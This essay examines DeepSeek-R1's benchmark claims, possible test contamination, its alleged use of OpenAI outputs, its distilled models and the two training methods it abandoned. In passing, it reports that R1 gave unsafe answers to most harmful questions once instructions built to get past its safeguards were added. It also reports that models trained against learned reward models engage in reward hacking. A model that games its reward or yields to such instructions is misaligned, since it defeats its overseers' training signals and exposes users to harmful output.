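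AIME scores may overstate R1's ability for another reason. DeepSeek mentions in the supplement that AIME was its "primary validation set" during early development, meaning the test it used to judge which approaches worked. Choosing methods by their results on an exam tends to favor those that happen to suit that exam, even if the model is never trained on its questions.

*MathArena* (2025) reports that, of more than 50 models tested on competitions from 2025, many had done better on AIME 2024 than their 2025 results would predict, often by 10 to 20 percentage points, which suggests contamination. DeepSeek's own figures show a smaller change for R1, from 79.8% on AIME 2024 to 75% on AIME 2025, while o1 went from 79.2% to 80%. But the 2025 result comes from only 15 problems, each worth 6.7 points, and its standard error could be as large as 11 points. R1's 2025 score is too high for a model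 that had mostly memorized AIME answers, but familiarity with the 2024 problems could still have added several points to its 2024 score.

New exams can also be contaminated, since versions of a few AIME 2025 problems were already online. *MathArena* describes these as mostly easier problems that did not affect the overall results.

Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, one of the referees for *Nature*, made a broader objection in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. He argued that a fixed set of problems can't show whether a model reasons or remembers, because it may have seen the answers in its training data. He also warned that training a model only on final answers gives no reason to believe that its written steps reflect how it found them. The first objection is strong for AIME 2024 and MATH-500 but much weaker for an exam written after the model's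 release. The second doesn't dispute the scores, only what people infer from them, since R1 can match o1's accuracy even if its chain of thought isn't a true record of how it works.

*Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a later essay about a critique in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence*, complains that the supplement counts the training problems without explaining where they came from or how DeepSeek collected them. That is slightly overstated, because DeepSeek did name Codeforces and AtCoder as sources of its cold-start programming problems. But the central complaint is fair. DeepSeek withheld the data, so nobody outside the company can search it for reworded test questions, and readers have to take the company's account of contamination largely on trust.

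### Did R1 learn from OpenAI's models?

The other dispute about R1's training data is whether DeepSeek trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. In January 2025, media reports suggested that researchers at OpenAI believed it had. If they were right, part of R1's ability would have come from OpenAI's models and not from DeepSeek's training method.

According to Scientific American, DeepSeek told the *Nature* referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. In the paper's supplement, DeepSeek says that the base model was trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that the company did not deliberately add OpenAI-generated text in the final phase of pre-training. DeepSeek also admits that some of the web pages contained "a significant number" of answers written by OpenAI's models, from which the base model may have learned indirectly.

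This admission matters because RL builds on what the base model can already do. A base model that had learned from good GPT-4 solutions would have given R1-Zero a better start. Other companies' models had the same advantage, since they also learned from web data that included a lot of AI-generated text.

DeepSeek is less likely to have copied o1's reasoning directly, because OpenAI hid the raw chains of thought from customers. And if the base model's data really ends in July 2024, it can't contain text from o1, which OpenAI announced that September. Neither point rules out that DeepSeek used OpenAI's final answers in later training. The reported denial covers reasoning examples but not the general examples in R1's fine-tuning data, some of which DeepSeek took from the data used to fine-tune V3.

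#### The Qwen2-Math-7B experiment

DeepSeek also offered as evidence an experiment in which it trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with RL for about 10,000 steps. The Chinese company Alibaba had released that model in August 2024, a month before o1, so the starting model could not have been trained on o1's outputs.

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's ordinary chat version | 7.9% | 4.6% |
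| Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero, after DeepSeek's RL | 22.3% | 18.1% |

On AIME 2024, this is a rise from about 2.4 problems to 6.7, and the final score is more than double GPT-4o's 9.3%. The AIME 2025 result is especially useful because that exam took place six months after the starting model's release. The experiment is good evidence that RL can greatly improve mathematical reasoning without any examples from o1. This evidence also doesn't depend on DeepSeek's account of its own pre-training data, because another company made the starting model.

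The experiment can't establish what went into R1. Qwen2-Math-7B appeared well after GPT-4, so its training data may have included answers from older OpenAI models. The experiment's score of 22.3% is also far below R1's 79.8%, and the result doesn't show what data went into R1's later stages. It doesn't measure the gain from RL exactly either, because DeepSeek compared the result with Alibaba's chat version and gave no score for the base model before RL.

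This also conflicts somewhat with DeepSeek's own experience early in the project, when the company tried RL on a different 7-billion-parameter model and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME. Qwen2-Math's specialized training in mathematics probably explains the difference.

Outside researchers mostly found DeepSeek's answer persuasive. Sun told Scientific American that the rebuttal was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication." Lewis Tunstall, another referee and an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, said he couldn't be completely sure that R1 had not learned from OpenAI's examples, but he thought other laboratories' replications had shown that the recipe was strong enough without them. That argument makes copying unnecessary to explain R1's results, though only the training data could show whether any took place.

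### Where these benchmarks stand in late 2026

The claim compares R1 with a model that is no longer among the best. When OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, Epoch AI ranked it first among the 86 models it was tracking. o1 now ranks 124th of 248, tied with eight others, and scores 141 on Epoch's combined index, against 173 for the best model.

Models' scores now differ little on the kind of competition mathematics that made R1 famous. On the hardest level of MATH, the best score is 98%, 3 points above o1's, but on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields, o1 scored 8% and the best model now scores 55%. Scores on MATH-500 were already close to the maximum in January 2025, so a tie between R1 and o1 on that test was weak evidence that they were equally capable.

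## The distilled models, and the two methods DeepSeek abandoned

With 671 billion parameters, R1 is too large for most people's hardware, so DeepSeek released six smaller models alongside it. It made them by distillation, in which a smaller model (the student) learns to reproduce the answers of a stronger one (the teacher). The students were four models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and two from Meta's Llama family. DeepSeek fine-tuned each on the 800,000 examples from stage 3, going through them two or three times, for a total of about 9 to 13 billion tokens. It didn't use RL on the students. It expected RL to improve them substantially but left that work to other researchers.

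The students started from models of different types as well as sizes. The 1.5B and 7B students began as Qwen2.5-Math models, which specialize in mathematics, and the 14B and 32B students began as general Qwen2.5 base models. The 8B student began as a Llama base model, but the 70B student began as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions.

According to the data section of the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the distilled models' reasoning examples came from Dev2, the checkpoint after the first RL stage. That makes Dev2 their main teacher, so "distilled from R1" isn't quite accurate either. Dev2 had not yet had the final safety training, and even that training gave R1 limited protection. In DeepSeek's own test, R1 without its external filter gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of harmful questions, and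 to 85.9% once DeepSeek added instructions designed to get around its safeguards. DeepSeek did not include the distilled models in that comparison, but people who download them also run them without the filter.

| | AIME 2024, % | AIME 2024, majority of 64 answers, % | MATH-500, % | GPQA Diamond, % | LiveCodeBench, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 52.7 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 83.3 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
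| Llama 8B | 50.4 | 80.0 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 80.0 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 70B | 70.0 | 86.7 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3 | 13.4 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The smallest distilled model scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME, which DeepSeek called remarkable. It also had a higher Codeforces rating, 954 against 759, but did much worse on GPQA's science questions and on LiveCodeBench. Beyond 14 billion parameters, size made little difference on AIME. The 32B model solved on average less than one more problem than the 14B, and the 70B did slightly worse than the 32B.

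### Do the scores hold up?

A single run on AIME's 30 problems is a very noisy measurement. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, ran the 1.5B model 64 times on AIME 2024, and its score ranged from 20.0% to 43.3% (6 to 13 problems). The 7B model's best run (70.0%) beat the 32B model's worst (60.0%). Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points between runs.

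Averaging helps only if the runs are independent. The random choice of tokens starts from a number called the seed, and runs with the same seed largely repeat the same answers. When Zhu and colleagues averaged 16 runs per seed, the 1.5B model's average still ranged from 18.3% to 36.7% across seeds.

With independent runs, the averages come close to DeepSeek's figures:

| | AIME 2024, DeepSeek | AIME 2024, Zhu and colleagues | AIME 2024, Hochlehnert and colleagues | AIME 2025, Zhu and colleagues | AIME 2025, Hochlehnert and colleagues |
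|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 31.2 | 28.7 | 23.7 | 22.3 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 54.4 | 52.3 | 40.0 | 39.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 69.2 | – | 52.0 | – |
| Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 71.8 | – | 56.6 | – |

DeepSeek's figures for the distilled models are among the best confirmed in its report. On MATH-500, Hochlehnert and colleagues got 84.9% for the 1.5B model and 94.1% for the 7B model, both about a point above DeepSeek's results. Zhu and colleagues found GPQA scores 2 to 7 points higher than DeepSeek's, but their default setup always put the correct answer first, and moving it lowered the scores.

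The three larger distilled Qwen models scored 14 to 17 points lower on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, while R1 scored about 5 points lower in DeepSeek's test on 15 of the 2025 problems. The 2025 exam may have been harder, which would hurt weaker models more. The training data for the underlying Qwen2.5 models may also have included the 2024 problems, since those models came out in September 2024, months after that exam.

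The evidence of contamination is stronger for MATH-500. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) concludes that Qwen2.5's pre-training left it open to contamination on widely used benchmarks, so RL results on these models may be unreliable. It notes that striking RL gains on Qwen2.5 seldom carried over to Llama. The gains from distillation did carry over, with the Llama students scoring 89.1% and 94.5% on MATH-500, close to the Qwen students. Some of the Qwen scores may be inflated, but memorized test questions can't explain distillation's success in general.

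### Distillation against RL on the same model

DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could do as well with RL as with distillation. It trained Qwen2.5-32B with RL for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science questions, then compared the result, Qwen2.5-32B-Zero, with the distilled model built on the same base.

| | RL only | Distillation only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
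| AIME 2024, % | 47.0 | 72.6 | 25.6 |
| MATH-500, % | 91.6 | 94.3 | 2.7 |
| GPQA Diamond, % | 55.0 | 62.1 | 7.1 |
| LiveCodeBench, % | 40.2 | 57.2 | 17.0 |

On AIME, the difference is almost eight problems out of 30. The RL run also took more compute. With 512 answers per step, the model had to generate more than five million answers, whereas the student only trained on 800,000 finished ones a few times.

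The comparison leaves out the compute needed to produce the teacher. Dev2 existed only because DeepSeek had used 101,000 GPU hours on R1-Zero and then more on R1's own reasoning RL. The experiment shows that once someone has a strong reasoning model, copying its answers is a better way to improve a small model than repeating DeepSeek's RL on it. It doesn't show that a laboratory can do without RL, because distillation passed on the results of RL on a model 20 times as large. DeepSeek wrote that advancing "beyond the boundaries of human intelligence" may still require stronger base models and larger RL runs.

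The size of the gap also depends on the teacher and the quality of the RL. *Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) compares DeepSeek's result with one from the French company Mistral. DeepSeek's distilled model averaged 71.55 across the four tests above, and its RL-only model averaged 58.45. For Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, the averages were 60.71 and 58.91, a difference of less than 2 points. Mistral's teacher and RL method both differed from DeepSeek's, so we can't tell from these averages which of them narrowed the gap.

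Later RL on Qwen2.5-32B did better than DeepSeek's, though only slightly on AIME. The DAPO system reached 50% on AIME 2024 in about half as many steps, still more than 22 points below DeepSeek's distilled model. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), however, ranks the DAPO model above a distilled version of the same base model. It compares them on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), Minerva (university-level science and mathematics) and MATH-500, but leaves out AIME, where distillation had its largest lead.

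On smaller models, distillation clearly outperformed RL. Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested several models built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Three versions trained with RL scored 23% to 31% on AIME 2024, against 21% for the base model and 52% for DeepSeek's distilled model. On AIME 2025, the RL versions scored 8% to 11%, the base model 9% and the distilled model 39%. The distilled model had an advantage because it could write up to 32,768 tokens and the others only 4,096. Still, it kept most of its gain over the base model on AIME 2025, while the RL versions' gains almost vanished.

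This fits DeepSeek's early experiments, in which RL failed to improve models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. As the answers grew longer, both models repeated themselves instead of reasoning better. Except with Qwen2-Math-7B, DeepSeek saw large gains only in models with at least 32 billion parameters, and it advised others to test RL on large models.

#### RL after distillation

DeepSeek's expectation that RL would improve the distilled models has proved partly right. Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested models that others had made by applying RL to the 1.5B distilled model. Most showed no significant improvement. The exception was DeepScaleR, which raised the score on AIME 2024 from 28.7% to 37.0% and on AIME 2025 from 22.3% to 30.3%.

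Mistral had more success with a larger model. *Magistral* (2025) reports that the company fine-tuned Mistral Medium 3 on about 1.3 million examples generated by R1, then ran RL on its most difficult questions. RL added more than 10 points on AIME 2025 and 5 on LiveCodeBench, which brought the model level with R1 in mathematics and programming. The two methods can therefore be used together, as they were in R1's own training.

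#### Does RL teach a model anything new?

Distillation may have a deeper advantage than efficiency. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts. Its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts is

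1 − 0.99^256 ≈ 0.92

So a model that looks hopeless on a problem at pass@1 may still be able to solve it.

The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, as expected, but the base models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds. This happened even with the DAPO model, which began almost 30 points ahead. A base model could also solve nearly all the problems that its RL-trained version could. DeepSeek's distilled 7B model, by contrast, stayed well above its base model however many attempts were allowed. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already find, while distillation can add new ones from the teacher.

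With enough attempts a model may guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand on the hardest AIME problems. In five of six clear cases, the base model had produced at least one correct chain of thought. They found the same pattern in programming, where guessing is nearly impossible. The result also fits how GRPO works, since a group of answers that are all wrong gives the model no training signal.

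DeepScaleR offers some independent support. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests, its lead over the distilled 1.5B model on AIME 2024 was 9.0 points with one attempt but only 0.2 points with ten. They found no consistent loss of variety after RL, but they allowed at most ten attempts, too few to test Yue and colleagues' main claim.

RL is still useful because a user who asks one question wants a correct answer the first time and can't pick the one good solution out of 256. Yue and colleagues did not test R1-Zero, and they left open whether much larger RL runs would change the result.

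#### The cost of long answers

Distilled reasoning models take a lot of computing to run for their size because they write so much. Boizard and colleagues had one teacher, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, answer the same questions with and without a chain of thought, and trained students of five sizes on each set. The reasoning examples were 5 to 20 times as long. Students trained on them usually did better than students of the same size trained on the short answers. But a larger student trained on short answers was usually the better choice for the same amount of computing, except on open-ended tasks from about 7 billion parameters upward.

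Reasoning could even make very small students worse. After training on mathematics data, a 0.5B student scored 9.2% on open-ended mathematics with reasoning and 14.5% without it, whereas a 14B student scored 81.3% with reasoning and 66.3% without. DeepSeek compared its students with other models only by score, so its table doesn't show this drawback.

### Process reward models

DeepSeek also described two approaches that it tried early in the project and abandoned. It published no scores, model sizes or training budgets for either, and it cautioned that its failures did not mean the methods couldn't work. Its reasons for abandoning them are therefore best read as an account of its own experience.

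One abandoned method was the process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning as well as or instead of the final answer. Unlike a reward for the final answer alone, step scores could show where the reasoning went wrong. DeepSeek gave three reasons for dropping the method.

**Steps are hard to define.** R1's reasoning changes direction instead of dividing neatly into lines, as a written proof may. Suppose R1 tries a substitution, makes no progress and goes back to factoring. It isn't obvious whether the failed attempt is one step or several, or whether a good scorer should penalize it.

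This is less of a problem when solutions are short and orderly. *DeepSeekMath* had tested GRPO with a reward for each step on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and it did somewhat better than GRPO with a reward only for the final answer. So DeepSeek already had evidence that step rewards could help, but without R1's long chains of thought.

**Steps are hard to judge.** DeepSeek found that labels produced by other models might not be good enough, and human labels were too expensive to collect at scale. Its *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), a model for writing mathematical proofs, partly avoids this problem. The team trained a verifier on proofs that experts had graded, then used repeated checks by the verifier to label new proofs automatically. The verifier looks for errors throughout a proof but grades it as a whole, so nobody has to divide it into steps. That means it isn't strictly a process reward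 model, but it rewards sound reasoning as well as correct results, which is what DeepSeek had wanted from one.

**The scorer gets hacked.** DeepSeek wrote that a process reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking". Of the three objections, this is the weakest argument against scoring steps in particular. *DeepSeek-R1* makes the same complaint about reward models that score only the outcome, and DeepSeek's one published example involves the helpfulness model. "Inevitably" also turned out to be too strong. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, DeepSeek kept improving the verifier as the proof-writing model improved, and trained it with a further check on whether the errors it reported were real. The resulting model reached gold-medal level on problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. DeepSeek had hoped to avoid this extra work on the scorer with R1, but it was worth doing for proofs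 because they have no final number to check.

In 2025, DeepSeek accepted that process reward models are good at picking the best of several finished answers and at guiding a search. But it objected that their benefit in large-scale RL was too small to justify the added computation.

### Monte Carlo tree search

The other abandoned method was Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which helped Google DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaZero master board games. Instead of writing one answer from beginning to end, the model explores a tree of partial answers. In general, the search repeats four steps:

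1. It follows the tree to a partial answer that looks promising or that it has rarely explored.
2. The language model writes one or more possible next steps.
3. A value model, a network that predicts how likely a partial answer is to end correctly, scores the result.
4. The search passes that score back to the earlier steps, which changes where it looks next.

DeepSeek prompted its model to divide its reasoning into tagged steps that the search could use. A value model trained in advance guided the search for answers to the training questions. DeepSeek then trained both the language model and the value model on the results and repeated the process. Ideally, each round would improve both models and lead to better solutions in the next, as had happened with AlphaZero.

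The first of DeepSeek's two obstacles was the number of possibilities. A chess position typically has a few dozen legal moves, but a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of more than 100,000, and a single reasoning step may contain dozens of tokens. DeepSeek limited how many continuations the search could try from each point, but this could leave the search stuck on a mediocre line of reasoning.

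The value model was the other obstacle. It guides every step, so its mistakes send the whole search in the wrong direction, and DeepSeek found it hard to train one accurate enough to keep improving. The supplement's comparison of GRPO with PPO, which also relies on a value network, offers indirect support. PPO worked best when a setting called λ was raised from 0.95 to 1.0, which reduces its reliance on the value network's predictions. At 1.0, PPO relies on the reward that an answer actually received and uses the prediction only as a baseline.

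The kind of loop DeepSeek wanted had already worked on small models. *rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), published shortly before R1's release, used four rounds of tree search and retraining. Its method eased both obstacles. Each step included Python code, and the search discarded steps whose code failed to run. The scoring model learned only which of two steps was better, which is easier than predicting an exact value. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 58.8% to 90.0% on the MATH benchmark and reached 53.3% on AIME 2024.

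rStar-Math's result shows that DeepSeek's obstacles were not fundamental, but DeepSeek's choice may still have been sound. Its distilled 7B model, which started from the same Qwen model as rStar-Math, scored 55.5% on AIME with a single attempt per problem and no search. rStar-Math had to search over many candidate solutions at test time to reach its score, but it did not need a teacher as strong as R1.

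Tree search has had its clearest success in formal mathematics, where a program can check every step of a proof. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which combines tree search with RL, helped the company reach silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Formal proofs have well-defined steps, and the checker rejects invalid ones immediately, so the search spends less time on bad steps and the value model's errors matter less. R1's free-form reasoning had neither well-defined steps nor such a checker. DeepSeek did see a use for MCTS after training, since a search guided by an existing value model can improve a finished model's answers, but it could not use the search to make the model itself steadily better.
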